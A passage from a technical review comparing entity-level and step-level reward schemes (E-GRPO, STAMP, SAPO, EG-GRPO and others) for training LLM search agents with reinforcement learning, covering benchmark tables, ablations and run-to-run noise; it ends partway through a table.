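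The difference in scoring could account for much of Search-P1's gain over Search-R1. Hao and colleagues scored several agents by both exact match and containment on four multi-hop benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 42.7% by exact match and 46.3% by containment, while R1-Searcher averaged 39.3% and 50.5%. Search-P1's lead over Search-R1 on the same benchmarks averages 4.8 points. Its largest leads, 13.7 and 16.3 points, are on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which are mostly single-hop, so a reference path can help least there.

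Two other comparisons don't depend on the published scores. On a private set of 1,000 advertising questions, Search-P1 scored 86.2% and Search-R1 scored 65.6%. Because the set is private, Xia and colleagues must have run both agents themselves. In their training curves, Search-P1 reached Search-R1's final accuracy of about 40% within 60 updates, while Search-R1 took more than 150.

The ablations are more informative because they compare versions of the same agent. Without partial credit for wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 44.8%. The loss was 3.2 to 3.7 points on multi-hop sets and 1.1 to 1.5 on the others, which is expected if near-misses matter most on long chains. Removing the reference path lowered the average more, to 42.0%. That loss was about 5.2 points on both multi-hop and single-hop sets, so the path helped even where there were few steps to credit. Every version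 kept some reward for the path, so the ablations include no outcome-only agent for comparison.

Search-P1 also uses a stronger model to write the paths and to judge the rollouts. When an 8-billion-parameter model judged the rollouts instead, average accuracy dropped by more than three points. E-GRPO does not need a stronger model for either task, and its smaller gains come from a comparison in which only the reward changed.

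## Tests of entity rewards by other teams

Four other teams tested entity rewards or similar rewards, and none found a consistent gain. Before E-GRPO appeared, two of the teams tested rewards of their own design. The other two trained agents with E-GRPO as a baseline for a rival method. In their tests, E-GRPO did better than outcome-only reward on some benchmarks and worse on others.

### A reward for retrieving the answer

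In May 2025, Jin, Yoon and colleagues added their retrieval reward to agents that already received exact-match and format rewards. The new reward gave an agent 0.1 for a wrong answer if a retrieved passage contained the correct one. The table shows the average exact-match percentage across all seven datasets and across the four multi-hop ones.

| Agent | All seven, without | All seven, with | Multi-hop, without | Multi-hop, with |
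|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 33.6 |

Three of the four agents did worse on multi-hop questions, where a reward for finding evidence ought to help most. The smaller PPO agent scored lower on all seven datasets. The other changes were small. When the team raised the reward's weight for the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent, its accuracy fell further. The team concluded that the outcome reward already teaches an agent to write good queries.

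The bonus was probably not too large. The format term already gave a well-formed wrong answer 0.2 at the smaller size and 0.4 at the larger. The 0.1 bonus therefore closed only an eighth of the remaining gap to a right answer at the smaller size and a sixth at the larger, while E-GRPO can close 30%.

This experiment says little about intermediate entities, though, because the reward pays only for retrieving the final answer.

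### A bonus that raised reward but not accuracy

The recall bonus in InfoAgent rewards intermediate entities. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on 5,700 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three weights for the bonus, where a weight of 0 means outcome-only reward.

| Benchmark | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
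| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

Outcome-only reward did best on all three benchmarks, though the largest drop on BrowseComp was only about ten questions. During training, reward rose with the entity-reward weight but accuracy did not, because failed rollouts received credit for the entities they had found.

Jayadas and colleagues saw the same effect in their small search agents. With one random seed, the rule that gave 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers produced the highest training reward of the three rules (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate (20.5%). A rising training reward is therefore poor evidence that an added reward works.

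Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the bonus goes to the whole rollout, so the search that found the entity gets no clear credit. That may well limit the method, but E-GRPO spreads its bonus the same way and still improved performance in its developers' experiments, so this can't explain why the results differ.

Their second explanation is that the training questions were easy enough for the outcome reward to teach most of what the agent needed. Their selection of questions supports this, since they kept only those that the starting agent solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Even at the lowest of those success rates, 25%, all eight rollouts would fail in only about 10% of groups, so few groups needed the bonus to provide a training signal.

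The weights were also far above E-GRPO's 0.3. In the earlier *Revenant* example with the recall bonus, the agents that gave two of the wrong answers, Jon Landau and Baz Luhrmann, had retrieved both entities. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the four rewards are 1, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45. The right answer has an advantage of +0.88 and these two wrong answers each have +0.41, so the update reinforces them too. Given such weights, the drop in accuracy was surprisingly small.

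### E-GRPO in the C-GRPO experiments

In January 2026, Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared their method, C-GRPO, with E-GRPO and outcome-only GRPO. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 832 worked examples, then trained them on 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a public set built by random walks through a knowledge graph. They trained the agents with a context limit of 64,000 tokens and tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. Each cell gives accuracy with outcome-only reward, then with E-GRPO.

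| Agent and context in testing | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 64,000 | 12.9 / 11.5 | 16.6 / 16.5 | 41.0 / 43.7 | 40.5 / 42.4 |
| 4 billion, 128,000 | 14.7 / 14.5 | 17.5 / 20.2 | 41.3 / 45.0 | 41.1 / 42.4 |
| 30 billion, 64,000 | 16.0 / 13.1 | 24.1 / 17.1 | 51.3 / 51.7 | 51.1 / 52.8 |
| 30 billion, 128,000 | 18.9 / 18.5 | 26.1 / 24.0 | 52.0 / 55.7 | 51.1 / 55.3 |

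E-GRPO scored higher than outcome-only reward on xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA in all eight comparisons and lower on BrowseComp in all four. Its worst result was a seven-point loss on BrowseComp-ZH, or about 20 of 289 questions. With the longer context, its average score was higher at both model sizes. Quoting only the 30-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp results at 64,000 tokens would make E-GRPO look much worse than the full table does.

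The gains from doubling the context to 128,000 tokens also suggest what the agents had learned. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter agent gained 8.3 points before reinforcement learning, 4.7 after E-GRPO and only 1.4 after outcome-only training. At 128,000 tokens it averaged 37.6% before reinforcement learning, 38.4% with E-GRPO and 37.0% with outcome-only reward. Much of what the agent learned from outcome-only training was apparently to finish within the training limit. It may have learned this less well from E-GRPO, which would explain much of E-GRPO's deficit at 64,000 tokens. The team does not report the number of unfinished E-GRPO rollouts, which could confirm this.

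Jayadas and colleagues found that whether agents finish can matter this much. On multi-hop questions, agents trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of rollouts, compared with 5.0% for agents whose reward combined word overlap with a format floor. Successful rollouts most often finished after two searches, and among rollouts that finished at that point, the exact-match agents were right slightly more often than the others.

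Zhang, Lv and colleagues also had their agents write research reports, which a language model graded on a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench. At 4 billion parameters, the E-GRPO agent scored 36.6 and the outcome-only agent 34.8. At 30 billion, E-GRPO scored 36.1, below both the outcome-only agent's 39.3 and the 37.5 of the model before reinforcement learning. The larger E-GRPO agent may have come from a bad training run, since all of the method's 30-billion-parameter scores come from that one run.

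They attribute E-GRPO's weakness to giving wrong answers any reward. When they extended their own quality reward to wrong rollouts, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 13.3 on BrowseComp, 14.0 on BrowseComp-ZH, 40.3 on xbench-DeepSearch and 40.8 on GAIA at the longer context. All four scores are lower than with outcome-only training. They argue that the problem is worst when many rollouts exceed the length limit. For example, in a group with one right answer and three near-misses that each receive a reward of 0.30, adding four over-length rollouts raises each near-miss's advantage from −0.58 to +0.20.

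This is a weakness of E-GRPO, but the ablation overstates it. C-GRPO's quality score accepts any names that the cited pages support, so a wrong answer can earn credit for well-documented claims about the wrong person. E-GRPO rewards only entities on the question-writer's list. In the same tests, it beat the extended C-GRPO reward on all four benchmarks.

### E-GRPO in the STAMP experiments

Xu and colleagues got the worst result for E-GRPO. They trained the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter agent with each reward, using 2,600 questions built from Wikipedia. Outcome-only reward gave 18.9% on BrowseComp, 30.8% on BrowseComp-ZH and 70.0% on xbench-DeepSearch, while E-GRPO gave 15.9%, 27.7% and 65.0%. Both improved on the starting agent's 11.1%, 20.4% and 57.0%.

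It isn't clear that they tested the published method. They describe their E-GRPO baseline as using "entity hit rate against the evidence graph as reward", but the appendix they cite for details lists only training settings, without an E-GRPO formula, a weight for the entities or a rule for dividing by the group's best rate.

Read literally, the team's description means that the hit rate was the whole reward, which would be a different and much worse method than E-GRPO. If the graph lists DiCaprio, *Titanic* and James Cameron, a wrong answer that names the first two scores 2/3. A correct answer that names DiCaprio and Cameron but not the film also scores 2/3, so training would treat the two alike. The team may instead have used the full E-GRPO rule and described it loosely.

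Their questions also had few hidden entities to reward. Besides the 40% with only one, 45% had two or three. If the answer always counts as one of them, 85% of the questions had at most two intermediate entities. This would explain why entity rewards produced only a small gain, but it would not explain a loss as well.

### How much could be chance

The next table shows, for each of these tests, the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the reward to an otherwise similar outcome-only agent. The averages cover different benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little.

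| Reward added | Agent | Benchmarks | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval reward | 3 billion, PPO | 7 | −4.9 |
| Retrieval reward | 3 billion, GRPO | 7 | +0.3 |
| Retrieval reward | 7 billion, PPO | 7 | −1.5 |
| Retrieval reward | 7 billion, GRPO | 7 | −1.0 |
| Recall bonus, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 14 billion | 3 | −1.3 |
| Recall bonus, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 14 billion | 3 | −1.8 |
| E-GRPO, DeepDive questions | 4 billion, 64,000 tokens | 4 | +0.8 |
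| E-GRPO, DeepDive questions | 4 billion, 128,000 tokens | 4 | +1.9 |
| E-GRPO, DeepDive questions | 30 billion, 64,000 tokens | 4 | −2.0 |
| E-GRPO, DeepDive questions | 30 billion, 128,000 tokens | 4 | +1.4 |
| E-GRPO as described with STAMP | 30 billion, 128,000 tokens | 3 | −3.7 |

E-GRPO's developers reported gains of 0.9 to 2.8 points. No team on either side reports repeating a training run with a different random seed, so noise may explain part of the conflict between their results.

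The nine runs by Jayadas and colleagues give a rough idea of how much noise to expect. The seed sets the order of the training questions and the random choices in each rollout. The table shows each run's best average exact match, in per cent, in the first 180 updates.

| Reward rule | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with format floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
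| Word overlap alone | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

Runs with the same reward differ by up to 5.2 points, or 6.1 points when each seed counts at its full length, although part of the larger gap comes from one seed having trained for longer. The standard deviation within each reward is about 2.1 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Every average change for E-GRPO, from its developers' +2.8 to the −3.7 above, is at most about 1.3 times that standard deviation in size.

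The comparison is only approximate. Agents with 0.8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on worked examples may vary more than larger agents that have been fine-tuned this way first. But Jayadas and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 51,713 questions, while xbench-DeepSearch has 100 and GAIA 103. The small test sets add noise to the published E-GRPO comparisons.

If single runs vary this much, a team would need about 17 runs with each reward for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. Jayadas and colleagues spent $120 to $140 on rented computing for one full run of the 0.8-billion-parameter agent, so all 34 runs would cost under $5,000. The same experiment with a 30-billion-parameter agent on the live web would cost far more, which helps explain why nobody has published one.

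The simplest reading is that E-GRPO has a small average effect, which could be positive or negative, and that much of the disagreement is due to chance. Differences between the experiments may explain some of the rest.

### Differences in the reward

The weight on entities explains the InfoAgent result fairly well. E-GRPO's gain disappeared when its developers raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested no weights between 0 and 0.5. The weight doesn't explain why the much smaller retrieval reward produced no gain. Neither of the two teams that tested E-GRPO itself reports the weight it used.

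How the trainer decides that an agent has found an entity may matter more. The retrieval reward and the recall bonus count what the search engine returned, and neither helped. E-GRPO counts names in the agent's thoughts, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues describe their baseline similarly, but the results were mixed.

A result from Xu and colleagues suggests that crude matching can reduce accuracy. Their method uses a language model to judge whether a cited page supports an entity or a relation. When they replaced the judge with string matching, BrowseComp accuracy fell from 20.9% to 15.6%, below the 18.9% from outcome-only training. E-GRPO's developers, by contrast, saw almost no change when they added aliases to their exact-match rule. But E-GRPO uses string matching only to recognise names in thoughts, while Xu and colleagues also used it to decide whether a page established a relationship,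 which is much harder.

### Differences in the models and questions

Both outside tests of E-GRPO used the "Thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which write long passages of reasoning before they act. E-GRPO's developers used "Instruct" models. Long reasoning can mention many candidate names, so a match may be weaker evidence that the agent has understood the clue. Nobody has compared match rates between the two kinds of model. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking agent gained slightly from E-GRPO on average, so not every Thinking model did badly.

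Question difficulty fits the pattern poorly. E-GRPO had its largest average gain, 2.8 points, after training on ASearcher, and its results on the harder DeepDive set were mixed. In theory, entity rewards should help most on hard questions, which produce more all-wrong groups. To compare difficulty, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues counted the tool calls in 800 solutions for each of several training sets. The average was 5.4 for ASearcher, with a median of one, and 9.5 for DeepDive.

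The number of updates differed too. E-GRPO's developers made about 80 updates of 512 rollouts each. The settings of Zhang, Lv and colleagues work out at about 420 updates of 128 rollouts, and those of Xu and colleagues at about 160 updates of 256. The total number of rollouts was similar, at roughly 41,000 to 54,000, but more updates give an agent more chances to drift towards whatever earns the entity reward, so a weight that is harmless over 80 updates may be harmful over 420.

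### The home advantage

Teams also tend to get better results from their own methods than other teams do. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) retested C-GRPO and STAMP in *EG-GRPO*, but did not include the similarly named E-GRPO as a baseline. C-GRPO's developers had found that it beat outcome-only training by an average of 6.0 points with a 30-billion-parameter agent at the longer context. Luo and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 points, and Xu and colleagues found a loss of 0.4. STAMP's developers found a gain of 3.5 points, and Luo and colleagues found 2.1.

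Tuning is one likely reason. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tried three non-zero weights for C-GRPO with their 4-billion-parameter agent. At the longer context, C-GRPO averaged 36.6% over four benchmarks with the best weight, 0.3, but only 30.8% with a weight of 0.1, compared with 30.5% for E-GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter agent of Luo and colleagues scored between 37.2% and 45.9% on GAIA, depending on the weight they gave to their step-level reward. With the worst weight, it scored below C-GRPO, their best baseline, which scored 38.2%.

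Both teams compared different weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, as E-GRPO's developers seem to have done. If the two teams ran E-GRPO only once, at a default weight, they tested a less carefully tuned version of it.

This is a more plausible explanation for E-GRPO's losses to C-GRPO and STAMP than for its losses to outcome-only reward. Outcome-only GRPO was also a baseline in those papers, so their developers had no obvious reason to favour it. But it has fewer settings to get wrong than E-GRPO because it needs no entity list, matching rule or weight, which is a practical advantage for anyone choosing between them.

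### When one team runs every method

A better way to remove the home advantage is for a team with no method of its own to run all of them. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, did this for four methods, though none uses an entity reward. They compared Search-R1's outcome-only reward with three ways of crediting individual steps:

- GiGPO compares steps that different rollouts took from similar situations.
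- IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.
- Tree-GRPO splits rollouts into branches and compares what follows.

All four used the same code and 9,000 multi-hop questions. The table gives average exact match over five datasets, in per cent. The tool-call format is the syntax the agent uses to write searches. Hermes is the format the Qwen models could already use, and the other is Search-R1's set of tags.

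| Model and tool-call format | Outcome-only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Outcome-only reward ranked first in three of the five settings. With Qwen3-8B, changing only the tool-call format moved outcome-only reward from first place to last. Two careful teams could therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders just because they used different tool-call formats.

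The search collection had an even larger effect. Many academic search agents, including Search-R1, use a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that it lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents for their three training datasets, which left 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions without the necessary evidence. With outcome-only reward, the model still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, probably by remembering or guessing, and training rewarded it for doing so. Training on a corrected collection raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between methods, and changed how the methods ranked. After the team removed the questions that lacked evidence, the choice of training collection changed accuracy by about one point at most.

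An entity reward wouldn't necessarily fix this problem, since E-GRPO also pays for names that the model remembers.

In the same study, Zhao, Ding and colleagues also tested whether better searching leads to better answers. On 2,000 further questions, they compared each trained agent's searches with those the untrained model would have made from the same point. GiGPO raised the share of supporting documents found per search from 40.0% to 49.6%. Outcome-only training lowered it from 41.7% to 37.2%, but that agent searched slightly more often and repeated itself less. The two agents' final accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5% for GiGPO and 64.0% for outcome-only training.

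## Rewarding the step that found the entity

The entity rewards tested so far credit a whole rollout for what a few of its searches found. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspected this was one reason their recall bonus didn't help. Other methods try to credit only the search or thought that made the progress. Their developers all report more accurate agents, but two of the methods lost their advantage over outcome-only training in most of the other settings tested.

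### One score for many searches

Suppose a rollout on the *Revenant* question makes ten searches. The second identifies DiCaprio, the fifth finds *Titanic*, the other eight find nothing useful, and the agent answers Jon Landau. E-GRPO counts two entities and gives the rollout a reward of 0.30, which became an advantage of −0.16 in the group worked through earlier. All ten searches get that same advantage. A rollout that found both names in its first two searches and gave the same wrong answer would also score 0.30, so the reward doesn't depend on which searches found the entities.

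Giving a separate bonus for each search doesn't fix this. Xu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO takes a single reward per rollout, so the trainer has to add up the bonuses, and the algorithm spreads the total evenly over everything the agent wrote. In this example, the eight useless searches would get four times as much of the bonus as the two useful ones.

Over many rollouts, training can still separate productive steps from unproductive ones, as it can with outcome-only reward. This takes a lot of data when few steps are productive, and Xu and colleagues' records contained few productive steps even when the answer was right.

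### Paying for each search as it happens

PPO can reward individual steps, as in TIPS and PiCA. A reward placed at the end of a search turn affects only the tokens before it.

StepSearch, a PPO method from 2025, rewards each search for the documents it retrieves. It trains on questions from MuSiQue, which lists the gold documents for each question. After every search, the trainer uses weighted word counts to measure how closely the results resemble each gold document, and rewards any improvement on the best match so far. It then subtracts the share of results that earlier searches had already returned. Suppose a question has three gold documents and a search raises the best match with one of them from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaged over the three documents, the gain is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If one of the search's three results is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33, and the search scores −0.13 despite making progress.

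Over four multi-hop benchmarks, StepSearch raised the average exact match of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 32.2% with outcome-only PPO to 36.2%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter agent from 17.9% to 29.4%. Most of the larger agent's gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The method also has a trajectory-level bonus for queries that resemble reference queries, but most of the improvement seems to come from the step rewards. Without them the larger agent scored 32.4%, and the smaller agent reached 30.0% with only the answer and step rewards.

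The 8-billion-parameter query rewriter in *QREF* completes its whole task in a single step, so there is no need to divide credit within a rollout. It receives the following rewards for each entity the step needs.

| Original queries | Rewritten queries | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it | Found it | +1.0 |
| Found it | Found it | +0.1 |
| Missed it | Missed it | −0.2 |
| Found it | Missed it | −0.8 |

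The trainer averages these values over the entities. If a step needs DiCaprio and *Titanic* and the agent's own queries found only DiCaprio, a rewrite that finds both gets a reward of 0.55, while one that finds *Titanic* but misses DiCaprio gets 0.1. A query counts as finding an entity when about three of its top ten results mention it, which screens out some chance mentions.

The developers first trained the rewriter to imitate GPT-5.2, then trained it with reinforcement learning using the entity reward. They tested the rewriter before and after reinforcement learning with two existing agents, which they did not retrain. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 2.4 points for WebSailor-32B and 1.4 for Tongyi DeepResearch. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entity reward, because the developers didn't train a version with a different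 reward. GPT-5.2, prompted to rewrite the queries, did better than the trained rewriter in seven of the eight settings, though it also wrote many more queries.

### Distance from the answer

Methods built on GRPO usually compute the rollout's advantage first and then adjust it for each step. Liu and colleagues measured how many links separate each entity from the answer and used that distance to set a step reward. For an entity $d$ links from the answer, the agent earns $2^{-d}$ when a search first returns it and the same amount again when the agent first names it in a thought. The name counts only if a search has already returned the entity, so, unlike under E-GRPO, the agent can't earn credit for a name it remembered or guessed.

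The example question asks for the birthplace of the director of *Inception*. The answer, London, is worth 1. Christopher Nolan, one link from the answer, is worth 1/2, and *Inception* itself is worth 1/4. An entity such as "science fiction", connected only to the film, would be worth 1/8.

Their training algorithm, Step Advantage Policy Optimization (SAPO), standardises the step scores within each rollout by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It clips the result to between −1 and +1. If $s_t$ is the clipped score of step $t$ and $A$ is the rollout's outcome advantage, the step's advantage is

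$$
A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,s_t,
$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The next table applies this to an invented rollout of five steps. To keep it short, it leaves out the credit for *Inception*.

| Step | Raw score | $s_t$ | Advantage if $A = +1$ | Advantage if $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the film; results name Nolan | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.87 | −1.13 |
| 2. Names Nolan in a thought; searches for his other films | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.87 | −1.13 |
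| 3. Searches for reviews of *Inception* | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4. Searches for Nolan's birthplace; results name London | 1 | +1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 5. Names London in a thought; answers | 1 | +1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The wasted search in step 3 gets a third as much credit as the search for the birthplace if the answer is right, and three times the penalty if the answer is wrong. The adjustment never exceeds half of the outcome advantage, so no step's advantage changes sign.

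The table also shows two weaknesses. The search that found Nolan gets slightly less than the ordinary outcome advantage, although the agent could not have looked up his birthplace without that search. This happens because the standardisation compares steps within one rollout and London is worth twice as much as Nolan. The last column would also apply to an agent that named London and then answered Los Angeles, so its wrong answer would get only half the usual penalty.

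Liu and colleagues trained agents with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They also compared the smaller agent with ARPO, which branches rollouts partway through and compares the branches. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, GRPO | 4.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| 8 billion, ARPO | 4.1 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 47.3 |
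| 8 billion, SAPO | 4.9 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 52.4 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 14.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| 30 billion, SAPO | 42.8 | 45.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 |

At 8 billion parameters, SAPO's average gain over GRPO is 1.5 points. It got one more correct answer than GRPO on GAIA and two more on xbench-DeepSearch. SAPO also beat ARPO, but ARPO is a weak baseline for accuracy because it did worse than plain GRPO on every benchmark. SAPO does train faster than ARPO, taking 13.3 minutes per step compared with 16.3 for ARPO and 13.1 for GRPO.

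The 28-point gain on BrowseComp for the larger agent is misleading. Liu and colleagues trained that agent with a context limit of 64,000 tokens but tested it with 128,000. In a repeat test at 64,000, GRPO scored 34.2% and SAPO 37.3%. At 128,000, the GRPO agent lost more than half of its accuracy, while the SAPO agent improved. The test setup may partly explain this drop, because MiroThinker, another team's agent, fell from 39.1% to 0.7% between the same two limits. At the three limits up to 64,000 tokens, SAPO led by 3 to 8 points on BrowseComp and by 6 to 9 on BrowseComp-ZH. These gaps better reflect the method's effect, although they too come from single training runs.

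Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller agent with each half of the reward on its own.

| Step reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 4.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 51.5 |
| First retrieval only | 3.4 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 45.6 |
| First naming only | 3.5 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 52.4 |
| Both | 4.9 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 52.4 |

They conclude that the agent needs both retrieval credit and naming credit. Retrieval credit alone could plausibly hurt by rewarding the agent for pages it then ignores, and they found that adding naming credit made the agent name more of the entities it retrieved. It is less clear why naming credit alone lowered the BrowseComp-ZH score by three points.

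The reward also depends on an accurate graph. When the team deleted 10% of the entities from the training graphs, accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 22.2% to 19.4%, about the same as with GRPO.

### Tracing cited pages back to a search

After a rollout ends, Xu and colleagues' method, STAMP, rewards the steps that first found the pages cited in the agent's final response. A judging model, GPT-5.1, reads up to 15 cited pages and decides which hidden entities and relations they support. Each supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, split equally if several pages support it. Each page's share goes to the step that first returned its address, even if the agent opened the page much later.

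Xu and colleagues chose the first appearance because they regard writing a good query as the hard part of the search. A cap of 0.10 limits the credit for any one step. If a step's credit is $c$, its advantage becomes

$$
A\,\bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,c\bigr).
$$

Suppose a search on the *Revenant* question is the first to return a page confirming that DiCaprio won the Oscar for the film, and the agent later cites that page. The search receives 0.03 for the entity and 0.03 for the relation, so $c = 0.06$. This raises its advantage from +1 to 1.06 in a successful rollout, or from −1 to −0.94 in a failed one. Steps without credit keep the original advantage.

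STAMP therefore still penalises every step of a failed rollout, but slightly less at the steps that found good evidence. Unlike E-GRPO, it never reinforces a wrong answer, but this also means it can never reinforce a good search in a failed rollout. It also gives no credit for a useful page that the agent read but didn't cite.

The team added STAMP to three different rollout-level rewards. All the agents started from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model.

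| Reward for the rollout | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only (GRPO) | +2.0 | +5.5 | +3.0 |
| E-GRPO, as the team describes it | +1.1 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| C-GRPO | +2.2 | +3.5 | +2.0 |

These gains over outcome-only reward are about 25 more correct answers on BrowseComp, 16 on BrowseComp-ZH and three on xbench-DeepSearch. Xu and colleagues suggest that STAMP adds less to E-GRPO because an entity reward already teaches the agent to recover entities. E-GRPO with STAMP still scored lower than plain GRPO on all three benchmarks.

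It is surprising that such a small adjustment had any visible effect. Only 10% to 12% of steps received credit during training, and their advantages could change by at most 10%, so the average size of the advantages across all steps changed by about 1% at most. Small changes can add up over about 160 updates if they are all in the same direction, but an adjustment this small also makes it more plausible that part of the gain was due to chance.

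The quality of the judging also matters. Replacing the judge with string matching took accuracy below that of plain GRPO on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch. Accuracy was 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, against 36.3% for the full method, and 65.0% on xbench-DeepSearch, against 73.0%. In a check of 200 rollouts, the judge agreed with people on 96.0% of entities and 97.3% of relations. Crediting every step that found a supporting page, not just the first, reduced accuracy to 19.2% on BrowseComp, 31.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and 71.0% on xbench-DeepSearch, at most one percentage point above plain GRPO on each.

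### Comparing steps that start from the same knowledge

SAPO compares a step with others in the same rollout, where early and late steps serve different purposes. EG-GRPO, from Luo and colleagues, compares a step with those in other rollouts that had established the same facts.

Each training question comes with a list of claims that the answer depends on. For the *Revenant* question, the list might have four: DiCaprio won the Oscar for the film, he starred in *Titanic*, *Titanic* came out in 1997, and James Cameron directed it. A judging model finds the first tool result that supports each claim. Each claim carries an equal share of the reward, here 1/4, which goes to the step that produced that result. Unlike STAMP, EG-GRPO doesn't require the agent to cite the page.

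A step also gets credit for what later steps find, discounted by 5% per step. If the first search establishes one claim, the second two and the third one, their direct rewards are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Adding the discounted later rewards gives totals of 0.95, 0.74 and 0.25. The first search gets the most because the others built on it. This added credit corrects the bias against early hops in the *Inception* example.

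These totals tend to fall during a rollout because less remains to be found, so comparing a first search with a third would be unfair. EG-GRPO therefore standardises each total against those of steps that began with the same claims already established. If there are too few such steps, it uses steps that began with the same number of established claims, and if there are still too few, it uses all steps for the question. It then clips the standardised total to between −5 and +5, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds it to the outcome advantage.

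Before training, Luo and colleagues ran eight rollouts on each of 320 questions and found that the median correct rollout had retrieved support for 42% of the claims, compared with 26% for the median incorrect one. So agents often answer correctly with support for less than half of the claims. Some claims may be unnecessary. In an example about a concert tour, two of the seven claims are that the tour visited Europe and that it visited Africa.

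They tested the method at two sizes on five benchmarks, including a newer edition of xbench-DeepSearch.

| Benchmark | 4 billion: GRPO | 4 billion: EG-GRPO | 30 billion: GRPO | 30 billion: EG-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 6.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 16.7 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 |
| GAIA | 34.8 | 45.9 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, May 2025 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 64.2 |
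| xbench-DeepSearch, October 2025 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

The average gain was 5.0 points for the smaller agent and 3.6 for the larger. During training, the smaller GRPO agent sharply reduced its tool calls, and the amount of evidence it found barely increased. The EG-GRPO agent reduced its calls more slowly and found steadily more evidence. GRPO's deficit could be partly due to its agent ending searches early. If so, some of EG-GRPO's benefit comes from keeping the agent searching rather than from crediting the right search.

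The same tests included STAMP. With the smaller agent, it beat GRPO by an average of only 0.9 points and did worse on the May 2025 edition of xbench-DeepSearch.

Matching knowledge states mattered less than expected from the design. A simpler version that compared every step with all other steps for the same question averaged 31.6% at the smaller size, against 32.3% for the full method and 27.3% for GRPO. Using only exact matches gave 30.1%, probably because different rollouts rarely establish exactly the same claims.

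Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SearchEyes*, also combine step-level and rollout-level advantages, for agents that search with images as well as text. Their search collection has exactly one document per entity, each with an identification number, so the trainer can identify which entity the agent retrieved without matching names. Their 27-billion-parameter agent beat the strongest open competitor by an average of 6.2 points on six benchmarks. We can't tell how much of that gain came from the step-level advantages, because the team also built its own training questions and search environment.

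### How much depends on the settings

The SAPO, STAMP and EG-GRPO teams retrained agents with different settings or with parts of the method removed. The next table compares each version's average accuracy with that of the same team's GRPO agent. It leaves out the tests with damaged graphs.

| Method and agent | Published version | Other versions tested | Of these, better than GRPO | Range of the others |
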